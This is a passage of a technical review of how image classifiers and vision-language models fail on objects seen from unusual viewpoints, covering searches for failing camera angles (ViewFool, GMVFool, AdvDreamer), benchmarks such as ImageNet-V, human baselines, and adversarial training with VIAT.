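ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects and none for the orange. The average was 84%, compared with about half in a similar test of AdvDreamer. The difference may arise because copies built from 100 photographs should be more accurate than copies built from one, but the two tests also used different classifiers and objects.

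An orange looks much the same from every side, so it may have no viewpoint that reliably causes errors. The footballs in *Strike (with) a Pose* likewise had very few. If ResNet-50 did misclassify the render of the orange, the error probably came from the copy or its lighting. Without the photographs, the orange might have counted as an eighth success.

Eight is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight is about 47% to 99.7%. The 800 frames add little information because frames from one video look nearly alike. All the results are for ResNet-50, so they don't show whether failures of a stronger classifier would persist as often. The school bus and the warplanes were presumably toys, since they stood on white paper. A photograph of a toy bus can differ from one of a real bus in more than viewpoint.

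The white paper under the objects makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, but it probably didn't cause the failures. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered a mug in 408 environments, ResNet-18 recognised it best against clean backgrounds and worst against cluttered ones. Dong and colleagues photographed four more objects without the paper and again got misclassified photographs of each, but they reported no failure rates.

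A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views in the rendered test, so videos from random angles might also have shown many failures. If each of eight objects failed independently with a probability of 54%, seven or more would fail about 6% of the time. The photographs show that the failures are real, but they are only modest evidence that the search found worse views than random choice would. Also filming each object from one or two random viewpoints would have settled this in a few minutes.

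The wrong labels also provide some evidence. ResNet-50 classified the school bus as a "harmonica" in the render and in all the published photographs from similar positions, so the same features probably caused the error each time. It classified one warplane as a "pinwheel" in the render, but as a "chime", a "go-kart" and a "mower" in the photographs. That viewpoint seems difficult in general, and the render predicted the failure but not the wrong label.

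### Recreating successes as well as failures

Leclerc and colleagues ran a physical test of 3DB in a studio room for which they had a fairly accurate 3D model. They used objects that they already had 3D models of or could scan. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 got wrong and, for comparison, five that it got right. They then recreated each scene by arranging the real object in the room, lining up the camera with a phone app they had written, and taking a photograph.

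In 85% of cases, ResNet-18 was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both. Half of the chosen renders were failures, so a simulation unrelated to reality would agree with the photographs 50% of the time on average, whatever the classifier's failure rate on the photographs. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that the renders predicted real behaviour. Comparing renders with photographs also covers more of the reality gap than the ViewFool comparison with source models, because the photographs had real lighting, a real background and a real camera.

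Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill. Metal reflects its surroundings, so its appearance depends on details of the room that a 3D model may lack. Copies built with neural rendering also have trouble with reflections, so a tester should photograph a larger share of the failures found for shiny objects.

The 3DB scenes were ordinary failures from simulation, whereas ViewFool reports the result of a long search for the highest loss. A search has more chances to exploit flaws in the renderer, so agreement for worst views could be lower than 85%. The 3DB design is still the better model for a new test, because photographing five predicted successes as well as five predicted failures takes little extra time and shows whether the simulation can separate real successes from real failures.

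### Accidental viewpoints

Some views are hard to label even in a perfect photograph. A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line, and a pencil seen end-on looks like a small disc. Vision researchers call these accidental viewpoints, because the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its three-dimensional structure, and a small camera movement would reveal it.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, use this sudden change to find accidental viewpoints. They look at a network's features, the list of numbers into which it converts a picture before any label is chosen. Write $g(v)$ for the features of the picture from viewpoint $v$, and $N(v,r)$ for the other available viewpoints within a distance $r$. The instability score is

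$$\text{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u \in N(v,r)} d\big(g(v),\, g(u)\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The score is the average change in the features when the camera moves slightly. Suppose a painting has views every 5 degrees. From the front, the distances to the two neighbouring views might be 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a score of 0.025. Edge-on, they might be 0.30 and 0.34, which gives 0.32.

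Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a view unstable if its score exceeds the 97th percentile for that network. They tested nine networks, including CLIP, on two collections. ABO contains 8,200 artist-made models of household products with 72 renders each, and CO3D contains 1.5 million frames from videos of about 19,000 real objects. They then clustered the unstable views into two groups by their features. Accidental views formed the tighter group, presumably because most of them show thin, flat shapes. The other group contains unusual views, such as objects seen from behind or upside down.

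The table shows how often CLIP recognised the objects. In the first two columns, CLIP matched pictures to written labels. ABO's categories overlap, so an answer on ABO counts as correct if the right label is among CLIP's top five. In the third column, a small classifier trained on CLIP's features chose the label.

| Type of view | ABO, top five labels | CO3D, top label | ABO, classifier trained on the features |
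|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.74% | 78.58% | 89.62% |
| Unusual | 42.56% | 68.45% | 73.97% |
| Accidental | 3.00% | 48.36% | 63.19% |

Five random guesses among ABO's 103 categories would include the right one 4.9% of the time, so CLIP's 3.00% on accidental views is slightly worse than guessing. But the classifier trained on the same features got 63.19% of these views right. The picture evidently still contains some information about the object, or the trained classifier has learned that a thin line in this collection is usually wall art. Either way, a score near zero doesn't prove that a view can't be labelled. The higher figure for CO3D is also hard to compare, because the accidental group there includes objects that were briefly blocked from view.

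### Using the instability score in a test

The score can flag views for a person to check, but it isn't accurate enough to exclude them automatically. Michalkiewicz and colleagues had a human annotator pick out 1,000 accidental and 1,000 non-accidental views from ABO. The automatic grouping agreed with the annotator on 78.3% of them, averaged over the nine networks. Agreement ranged from 68.84% for CLIP to 88.19% for DINO, a network trained without labels. Average agreement rose to 89.8% when all unstable views counted as accidental, so it is easier to detect that a view is unstable than to identify why. A tester who discarded every view in CLIP's accidental group could therefore lose real failures.

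A high score can also come from a floating fragment in the render, which changes the features abruptly if it covers the object from one position but not from the next. And the classifier can be wrong even where the score is low. If it fails on every view of a chair from behind, its features may be quite similar across those views.

The nine networks agreed only partly on which views were unstable. For each pair of networks, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that both placed in a group by the number that at least one placed there. The average was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones. If two networks' groups are the same size, these scores mean that they share about 68% of their accidental views and about 21% of their unusual ones. The 0.99 is weak evidence of agreement, because only 3% of views can exceed the threshold and any two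 networks would therefore score at least 0.94.

The difference between 0.52 and 0.12 makes sense because the object's geometry determines its accidental views, while unusual views also depend on a network's training images and design. A tester should therefore calculate the score with the model under test. A view that is unstable for several unrelated networks may be accidental and is worth checking, but views that cause errors in one classifier often cause them in others without being accidental.

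Views that cannot be labelled can still be useful to a tester. Michalkiewicz and colleagues (2025) suggest in the supplement to the conference version that a model could express uncertainty about an ambiguous picture instead of giving a confident wrong description. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, described a couch seen from an accidental viewpoint as a mobile phone. The tester can leave unlabelled views out of the failure rate and report separately how often the model answered confidently on them.

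### What people recognise from odd angles

People can usually label objects in unusual poses. Without a time limit, the people tested by Ollikka and colleagues recognised nearly all rotated objects, taking only about two seconds on average. They had already seen the same pictures briefly in a timed test, which may have helped slightly.

Many of the errors people made after only 40 milliseconds were on objects whose long axis pointed towards the viewer, such as a corkscrew or a violin. In others, the angle hid a distinctive part, such as the face of a watch. These views resemble accidental viewpoints because they hide much of the object's structure, but people recognised nearly all of them with more time.

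In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) gave 15 people a harder task. The participants sorted renders of 176 objects into 16 categories. Each render appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a coloured pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. People were more accurate than the networks at every angle of rotation. Both people and networks did worse on side views and worst on views from the top and bottom.

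A time limit on human viewers affects some views more than others. Abbas and Deny cite earlier experiments in which the time people needed to recognise an object rose linearly with its angle from upright, whereas an ordinary image classifier uses the same amount of computation on every picture. A test that allows people only a glance would exclude many of the steeply tilted views at which classifiers also fail, because people wouldn't recognise them in time, making the classifier look better than it is.

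Errors by other networks can't replace human judgement either, because a view that every available network gets wrong may still be easy for a person. Ollikka and colleagues compared rotated views that the network EfficientNet had labelled correctly with views it had got wrong. Five other networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the first set and 54.2% on the second, while human accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sets, even with a time limit. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people recognised it from its overall shape.

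### Choosing a human standard

People judging whether a view is labellable should have unlimited time, because their judgment is meant to show whether the picture contains enough information. Limiting their time tests whether a person would have done better than the classifier in the same situation. That comparison may matter for a driver or a guard watching a screen, but the tester should report it separately.

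A reasonable rule is to show each photograph to ten people and call it labellable if at least nine choose the right name. With two labels to choose from, a picture would pass 1.1% of the time if all ten people guessed. At the 98.9% accuracy people reached in the untimed test, 99.5% of pictures would pass. At the 88.4% they reached after 150 milliseconds, 67% would pass, and at the 69.8% they reached after 40 milliseconds, 15% would. These figures are rough because real pictures differ in difficulty, but they show how strongly the time limit affects the number of failures a test reports.

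The choice of labels also matters, because if the only options are "school bus" and "harmonica", a person who can't tell what the picture shows might still work out the answer. A list of 10 to 20 plausible names, including the classifier's wrong answer, is a stricter test. The tester should accept everyday synonyms and include some ordinary views, to avoid counting an odd view as unlabellable just because a person doesn't know the object's name.

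Each person judging the pictures should see a given object from only one viewpoint, because recognising an object once makes it much easier to recognise from other angles, as Ollikka and colleagues note. For the same reason, the people who photographed the object or ran the search shouldn't be judges.

People can sometimes see an object's shape without knowing its name, as with an unfamiliar machine part. The benchmark MOCHI, by Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, doesn't require people to name objects. In about 35,000 trials, more than 500 people saw sets of three pictures from random viewpoints and picked the one that showed a different object. A tester could use such a task for specialised equipment by showing people the failing view, an ordinary view of the same part and a view of a similar part. If people can match the two views of the same part, the failing view still shows the part's shape,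 and the tester can ask a technician who knows the equipment to name it.

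## Comparing models on benchmarks of difficult views

Running a separate search for each classifier requires rendering thousands of new views of every object. Searching once against one classifier, saving the renders, and testing every other model on the same images takes less computing time. Dong and colleagues did this because their searches took about 4.5 hours per object. Searching 100 objects separately for each of 40 classifiers would have taken about 750 days on one graphics card, whereas a classifier can label 10,000 saved images in minutes.

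Faster renderers have made it more practical to run a fresh search for each model. GMVFool takes three minutes per object, so a search over 100 objects takes five hours, which is manageable for a handful of models. But a test on a fixed set is easier to repeat, and people can check the pictures in advance. A fixed set also suits commercial models that a tester can only reach over the internet. At 5,000 views per object, a search over 100 objects needs 500,000 paid queries, while a fixed set of 10,000 pictures needs 10,000. The search also normally needs the model's score for the right label, which such services may not provide, whereas the fixed set needs only the model's answers.

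A fixed set measures a model's average accuracy on views that were hard for some other model, so it doesn't show where the tested model itself is weakest. The transformer Swin-B, for example, failed on 59.62% of the views that Dong and colleagues had found against ResNet-50. When Ruan and colleagues later ran ViewFool against Swin-B itself, Swin-B failed on 73.85% of the resulting views, although the two experiments probably used different objects.

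### ImageNet-V and transfer between models

ImageNet-V contains 10,000 renders of the 100 bought 3D models. Dong and colleagues drew 100 views of each object from the distribution that ViewFool fitted against ResNet-50, and rendered them on a white background. They chose ResNet-50 because its difficult views misled other networks more often. The table gives the share of views from searches with the entropy term that each of nine other networks got wrong.

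| Network | Type | Views found against ResNet-50 | Views found against ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 86.52% | 82.83% |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 82.00% | 78.73% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | convolutional | 82.00% | 79.07% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 79.07% | 77.45% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | 82.62% | 74.92% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 79.11% | 73.97% |
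| DeiT-B | transformer | 69.35% | 69.45% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 59.62% | 59.01% |
| Mixer-B | neither | 90.37% | 85.72% |

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture instead of splitting it into patches as a transformer does. The views found against ResNet-50 were harder for eight of the nine networks, by about 3 percentage points on average.

These rates look high partly because unusual views are hard in general. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 got about half of random views wrong, and Dong and colleagues don't report random-view results for the other nine models. Ruan and colleagues report them for three of those nine in a later experiment. DeiT-B failed on 32.25% of random views, Swin-B on 19.88% and EfficientNet-B0 on 79.18%. DeiT-B and Swin-B, both transformers, failed two to three times as often on the transferred views. EfficientNet-B0 failed about equally often on both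 kinds, though it already got most random views wrong. Even allowing for different objects, the results for DeiT-B and Swin-B are good evidence that a search against one network finds views that are hard for others too.

In 2022, Dong and colleagues reported results for 40 classifiers, most of them trained on ImageNet alone. Most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but the highest score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. That score came from ViT-H, a very large transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a method called MAE. Swin-L, another transformer, scored 47.40%.

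The order of these two is uncertain. ImageNet-V has 10,000 pictures but only 100 objects, and a model's results on pictures of the same object tend to agree. In the extreme case where all 100 views of each object have the same result, the set is only as informative as 100 independent pictures, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### ImageNet-V+ and the first vision-language results

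ImageNet-V+ (2023) has ten times as many objects as ImageNet-V. Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool against ViT-B/16 to find difficult views of 1,000 computer-made objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet categories, and rendered about 100,000 pictures. They tested the same kinds of classifiers as on ImageNet-V, and the MAE-trained ViT-H again did best, but its accuracy was lower, at 29.37%. The objects, the search method and the target network had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

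They also tested vision-language models. The middle column of results covers ordinary renders of objects from the same collection.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Ordinary renders | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 66.06% | 52.88% | 26.22% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.12% | 53.36% | 2.51% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.74% | 58.59% | 29.24% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.94% | 66.60% | 37.99% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.96% | 76.16% | 48.49% |
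| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 70.02% | 70.73% | 40.08% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.86% | 76.38% | 50.05% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.40% | 83.76% | 57.92% |

Ruan and colleagues measure how far each model's score drops from photographs to difficult views. The drop is 19.48 points for the best model, BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, and 33.47 for CLIP ViT-L/14. But BLIP-2 scored higher on ordinary renders than on photographs, and ordinary renders are the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of viewpoint. Measured from renders, BLIP-2 lost 25.84 points and CLIP lost 27.67, so the two models' losses are much closer than the published figures.

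CLIP ResNet-50's score of 2.51% is odd. The model got more than half of the ordinary renders right, and nobody had searched for views that would fool it, yet it scored far below an ordinary ResNet-50's 15.74%. I would want someone to repeat the measurement before I drew any conclusions from it.

Most of the vision-language models beat the best ordinary classifier, but they may have had an easier task. The ordinary classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, while a vision-language model chooses from whatever list the tester writes. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) tests OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14, and its figures imply a score of 75.2% on all 1,000 ImageNet categories before any retraining. CLIP's score in the table is higher, at 81.96%, which suggests that it chose among only the 100 relevant labels.

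### The model used for the search is at a disadvantage

Suppose two equally good models each fail on 30 of 100 views and share 15 of those failures. On a benchmark made of the first model's 30 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A benchmark made of the second model's failures reverses the result. Real benchmarks are less extreme, because they sample whole regions that include some views the model classifies correctly, but they are still biased against the model whose failures were used to build them.

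The disadvantage to the network used in the search is visible in ImageNet-V+. ViT-B/16, which GMVFool had searched against, scored 11.80%, while ResNet-50 scored 15.74%, DeiT-B 17.46% and Swin-B 24.00%. Of the eight ordinary networks with published figures, only Inception-v3 did worse, at 11.33%. The design of ViT-B/16 can't be the reason, because DeiT-B has practically the same design and differs mainly in its training. When Ruan and colleagues searched against each network separately, the order of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 reversed, with ViT-B/16 right on 29.10% of the views found and ResNet-50 on 8.98%. They had trained both networks on only the 100 categories for that test, so the order is more informative than the exact percentages.

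ResNet-50 is at the same disadvantage on ImageNet-V. It correctly classified about 11% of views from the distributions behind that set, compared with about 13% for VGG-16, an older and generally weaker network. The other published ResNet-50, which had probably been trained differently, scored 23.56%, so being the target of the search may have lowered the first network's accuracy by about 12 points.

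The clearest evidence comes from AdvDreamer, which works from a single photograph. Ruan and colleagues searched for difficult views separately against OpenCLIP and BLIP, then tested each model on both sets of images.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP's accuracy | BLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution found against OpenCLIP | 18.0% | 30.7% |
| Centre of the distribution found against BLIP | 34.7% | 17.3% |
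| Samples from the distribution found against OpenCLIP | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Samples from the distribution found against BLIP | 59.3% | 51.3% |

On images from the centres of the distributions, the model targeted by the search came last by a wide margin. On samples from the whole distributions, OpenCLIP led on both sets, and BLIP did slightly better on the pictures found against itself than on the other set. A benchmark that samples from wide distributions, as ImageNet-V does, should therefore be fairer than one that keeps only the worst view of each object, although ViT-B/16's score shows that some bias remains.

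Language tests have the same problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) selected test questions that one model got wrong and found that this could change the ranking of other models. It could be especially unfair to models built on the same pretrained model as the one used for filtering. On two of the hardest filtered sets, all models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank. Seven of the eight ordinary networks tested on ImageNet-V+ also scored close together, between 11% and 18%. With 1,000 objects, each of those scores has a margin of error of up to about 2 points, so many of the differences in rank could be due to chance.

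A simple precaution is to leave the targeted model out of the ranking, as Ollikka and colleagues did with EfficientNet, which they had used to choose their rotated pictures. Models similar to the targeted one may still be at a disadvantage, so it is better to search against several unrelated models and score each model only on views found against the others. Different networks share only a small part of their unusual unstable views, so one network's failures are a poor sample of what is hard for models in general.

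### White backgrounds, rigid objects and 100 categories

Dong and colleagues used white backgrounds so that only the viewpoint would change. This helps isolate the cause of a failure, but a score on such pictures doesn't predict accuracy in a cluttered warehouse. The background there might confuse a classifier, or it might help, since a forklift is easier to identify among pallets than in empty space.

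Both sets also contain only a small part of what ImageNet covers. The objects in ImageNet-V are rigid, which leaves out the roughly 400 ImageNet categories that are animals. A dog seen from above may also be lying down or curled up, and moving a camera around a fixed 3D model can't reproduce that. The 100 objects in ImageNet-V aren't spread evenly across categories. Four are studio couches and three are street signs, so a classifier that does poorly on couches can lose up to 4 points.

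The gap to 100% may include errors that even a better model could not avoid, because some of the renders show poorly reconstructed undersides. Dong and colleagues say that people easily recognise the objects from the worst viewpoints, but they give no measured human score. Measuring one on a few hundred randomly chosen pictures from each set would take little work and would make every other score easier to interpret.

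### What the scores show about architecture and size

Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers handle viewpoint changes better than convolutional networks. The ImageNet-V scores are weak evidence for this, because the search for the benchmark's views had targeted a convolutional network. A later experiment, which ran a separate search for each network, is stronger evidence. The convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 misclassified 91.50% and 95.64% of the views ViewFool found for them, compared with 80.37% and 73.85% for the transformers DeiT-B and Swin-B. The difference between the two kinds of network was even larger on random views.

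These two transformers were more robust than these two convolutional networks, but it is much less clear that their architecture is the reason, because the networks also differ in size, training methods and possibly training data. On ImageNet-V, Liu and colleagues measured 22.0% accuracy for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and 20.2% for the smaller Swin-B. A plain ViT-B scored 13.3% in the same test, barely above ResNet-50, even though the set was built to fool a ResNet-50. I think training quality explains more of the ranking than architecture does.

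Larger models of the same family generally scored higher on both sets. The three OpenCLIP models in *Omniview-Tuning* were trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, so training data doesn't explain the differences between their scores. Before retraining, they scored about 37% (ViT-B/32), 44% (ViT-B/16) and 53% (ViT-L/14) on ImageNet-V+. The first two have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into patches half as wide. It scored 7 points higher than ViT-B/32 on difficult views but only about 1 point higher on ImageNet. Finer patches evidently help with odd angles, perhaps because a foreshortened object covers fewer pixels.

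The advantage of size is less certain when each model gets its own search. In the AdvDreamer experiments, OpenCLIP models with 149 million, 428 million and 2.5 billion parameters were right on 54.0%, 50.9% and 53.5% of the sampled pictures. They also scored almost the same after random changes to the object. Damage from cutting out and rebuilding the object may have limited all three scores and hidden a real difference. Alternatively, a larger model may handle a smaller model's failures well but have just as many of its own. A fixed set would then make size look more useful than it is.

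### MM3DTBench and models that answer questions

ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ test whether a model picks the right label. MM3DTBench (2025), introduced with AdvDreamer, tests models that answer questions in words. It has 215 pictures, some generated by AdvDreamer and others photographs or video frames of real objects arranged to match. Each model chooses an answer from a list and also describes the picture freely. GPT-4 then marks the answers without access to the picture.

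Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-4o, CogVLM and InternVL did best, while most of the others scored below 50%. Claude 3 scored 30.0%, with a margin of error of about 6 points for the 215 pictures. A bigger problem is that the test mixes generated and real pictures. In the physical experiment, OpenCLIP had failed on every generated picture but on only about half of the matching video frames, so a combined score may understate how well a model handles real objects. Separate scores for generated and real pictures would be much more useful.

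In a related experiment, the search may have caused only a small part of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o correctly answered 75.4% of questions about ordinary photographs, 56.3% after random changes to the object's pose, position and size, and 50.7% on pictures from a search against CLIP. Random changes account for 19 of the 25 points lost, and those 19 points include any loss caused by the image processing.

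Ollikka and colleagues rendered complete 3D models, so their results did not involve that processing. The scores on rotated objects, with two labels to choose from, were as follows.

| Model | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
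| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Claude 3 Opus could score below the 50% expected from guessing because Ollikka and colleagues counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. EfficientNet's failures also carried over to some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 32 points less accurate on the poses that EfficientNet got wrong than on those it got right, and GPT-4o was 18 points less accurate. For the two Gemini models, the difference was under 5 points. Difficult views transferred well between most 2024 models but hardly at all to the best ones, so a benchmark built against an old classifier may be of little use for finding a strong model's weaknesses.

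### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly measure abilities other than naming objects. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (December 2025) tested seven image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into features for other programs to use. They used real photographs of objects from 15 categories, at angles up to 90 degrees from a starting view. Their program stored labelled patches of pictures taken from some angles, then marked out the objects in pictures from other angles by finding the most similar stored patches. The score is the overlap between the marked region and the true one, from 0 to 1.

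With stored pictures from four angles, DINOv3 scored 0.809, CLIP 0.755 and TIPS 0.667. With stored pictures from only the starting angle, they scored 0.773, 0.701 and 0.462. TIPS was the only encoder whose relative score fell by more than 10 percentage points from one 15-degree step to the next. The others got worse gradually, which is encouraging, but the scores are averages over moderate angles, and nobody searched for difficult ones. The scores also don't predict recognition well. SigLIP2 came last with four stored angles and second to last with one, while its predecessor SigLIP did about as well as GPT-4o at naming rotated objects.

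*Ultimate3D* (2026) tests whether models can tell which way an object faces and where the camera is. The older and newer models it compares, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, did poorly without special training. LLaVA-1.6-13B, an older open model, got the object's orientation right 16.1% of the time before such training and 72.4% afterwards. A model can fail this test and still name the object correctly, just as a person can recognise a chair without being able to estimate its yaw. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, and finds that they struggle to match objects between pictures and to notice contradictions. These are weaknesses in spatial understanding, but neither benchmark tests recognition from a single unusual angle.

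There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on ImageNet-V, ImageNet-V+ or MM3DTBench, and no published searches for the viewpoints at which they fail. They very probably score much higher than the models tested from 2022 to 2024, given that Gemini 1.5 had almost matched people on rotated objects by then. How often they fail at their own worst viewpoints is unknown. Anyone who needs a figure for a current model has to measure it. A useful first test needs only a few hundred photographs of the relevant objects from ordinary, random and previously difficult viewpoints, with the same photographs shown to people for comparison.

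## Training classifiers on rendered views

A search for failing viewpoints also produces labelled training images, because the tester knows which object each render shows. Training on these images makes a classifier much more accurate on difficult renders, even of objects that were not in its training data, but improves its accuracy on photographs much less.

### VIAT and its training loop

Ruan and colleagues developed GMVFool as part of a training method called VIAT, short for viewpoint-invariant adversarial training. It has the same structure as adversarial training against pixel changes, but the harmful change is a camera position:

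$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{p_i}\ \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(v)),\, y_i)\big] + \lambda\, H(p_i) \Big\}$$

Here $W$ is the network's weights, $R_i(v)$ is the render of training object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, and $p_i$ is that object's distribution of bad viewpoints. The inner maximum is the search that GMVFool performs. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the views found.

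Each change to the weights can move the failing regions, so in principle every search should start again after every training step. With 900 training objects and 5,000 renders per search, that would mean 4.5 million renders per step. VIAT takes several shortcuts:

1. Train the network on ImageNet photographs of the relevant categories.
2. Run GMVFool on every training object, with 15 bell curves per object and 50 rounds of 100 views.
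3. In each later epoch (a pass through the training data), pick one object per category at random and continue its search for 10 rounds. Leave the other distributions as they are.
4. For each object in a training batch, draw a viewpoint from its own distribution half the time and from that of another object in the same category the other half. Render the object from that viewpoint.
5. Mix the renders with ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32, and update the weights.
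6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network has trained for 60 epochs.

Step 3 cuts the search in each epoch from 900,000 renders to 100,000. As a result, an object goes nine epochs on average between updates, and in the meantime the network trains on views that an earlier version of it misclassified. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* argues that the distributions are wide enough to stay useful for that long.

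Sharing distributions in step 4 addresses overfitting to a few views, which starts late in training as the distributions narrow. Borrowing viewpoints from another sofa adds variety, and the borrowed views are still likely to be hard because classifiers tend to fail on similar objects at similar angles. *Omniview-Tuning* reports that training a ResNet-50 this way takes around 400 GPU-hours, even with these shortcuts.

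### The IM3D objects

Ruan and colleagues built the IM3D collection for this training. It contains the 1,000 objects shown in ImageNet-V+ and an Instant-NGP copy of each. Each of the 100 categories has nine objects for training and one for testing. CO3D has more than 18 times as many objects but only 50 categories, and its videos don't cover all sides of an object evenly.

The pictures used to build the copies were all taken from the upper hemisphere, but the search uses ViewFool's bounds, which seem to extend well below the object. Some of the training renders therefore probably show badly reconstructed undersides. A network could learn to label these renders partly from their defects, which would also help it on the test objects, because their copies have the same kind of defects.

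### Results on new renders

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 100 categories and on difficult renders of the test objects. "Common views" means the team added renders from angles typical of ImageNet, such as hot dogs seen from above.

| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViewFool's views | ResNet-50, GMVFool's views | ViT-B/16, GMVFool's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
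| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 29.10% |
| Common views added | 85.76% | 16.52% | 19.30% | 46.48% |
| Random views added | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, searching with ViewFool | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, searching with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 83.13% |

VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on GMVFool's views by 51 percentage points without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The test objects were new to the network, so this is an advance on the 2019 experiment in which AlexNet learned to recognize 30 objects but learned little about others of the same kind. With only 100 test objects, a score near 60% has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is far smaller than the gains.

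Training on random views, which requires no search, gave ResNet-50 almost half of VIAT's gain and ViT-B/16 about 70% of it. A tester with limited computing time should try random views first. VIAT's search added another 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16.

Adding common views to the training data more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult angles, even though the common views include no unusual angles. The most likely explanation is that the network became familiar with how rendered objects look, which helps from any angle.

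Ruan and colleagues also conclude that GMVFool's varied views prevent the network from overfitting to one search method, but the evidence for this is weak. A network that had overfitted to ViewFool should do better on ViewFool's views than on GMVFool's, but the network trained with ViewFool did slightly worse on them (55.12% against 58.75%).

### Much smaller gains on photographs

The same ResNet-50 networks were also tested on several other test sets, using only the categories that overlapped with the training set. Among these, MIRO and OOWL contain photographs of each object from many angles.

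| Test pictures | Photographs only | Random renders added | VIAT | Gain from VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM3D test objects, GMVFool's views (renders) | 8.98% | 33.52% | 59.61% | 50.6 points |
| ImageNet-V (renders) | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% | 10.8 points |
| MIRO (photographs) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% | 8.5 points |
| ObjectNet (photographs) | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% | 1.5 points |
| ImageNet-R (artistic pictures) | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% | 1.5 points |
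| CO3D (video frames) | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 1.4 points |
| OOWL (photographs) | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% | 0.7 points |

On frames from Objectron's videos, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras and averaged 2.3 over five categories.

Part of the difference is expected. The first row contains views chosen to cause errors, so it leaves the most room for improvement, while many errors on ObjectNet come from odd backgrounds or objects. But accuracy on ObjectNet had varied by 20 points between the easiest and hardest rotations, so a network equally accurate at every rotation should have gained much more than 1.5 points.

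It isn't clear that viewpoint training caused the ObjectNet gain, because accuracy improved by the same amount on ImageNet-R, where unusual angles are at most a small part of the difficulty. Longer training on more varied pictures may have slightly improved accuracy in general.

The results on MIRO are the best evidence that some of what the network learned about viewpoint carries over to real objects. VIAT gained 8.5 points there, whereas random renders gained 1.4. MIRO's cameras cover all directions around each object, so it tests viewpoint more thoroughly than the other photographs do. However, it has only 120 objects, and it may resemble the renders more closely than the other photographs do, since both MIRO and the renders show single objects without clutter.

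In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of familiarity with renders. They fine-tuned programs that detect cars and other road users, replacing some of the training photographs with renders from the same camera positions, so the renders added no new viewpoints. Two programs' detection scores on new renders rose by 74.1% and 45.5%, while their scores on real pictures fell slightly. The team wanted this effect, because a simulated driving test is only useful if the software reacts to renders as it does to photographs. The result is also a warning for anyone trying to fix viewpoint failures, because it shows that a network can improve greatly on renders without learning anything about new angles.

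### Why the ImageNet-V+ scores overstate the benefit

VIAT's largest published gain is on ImageNet-V+, where it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11.80% to 75.49%. Swin-B's accuracy rose from 24.00% to 79.25%. VIAT trains on 900 of the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+, so these scores mostly measure performance on objects seen in training. ViT-B/16 had a further advantage because GMVFool found the ImageNet-V+ views by searching against the same architecture, and the model's own training had started with a similar search.
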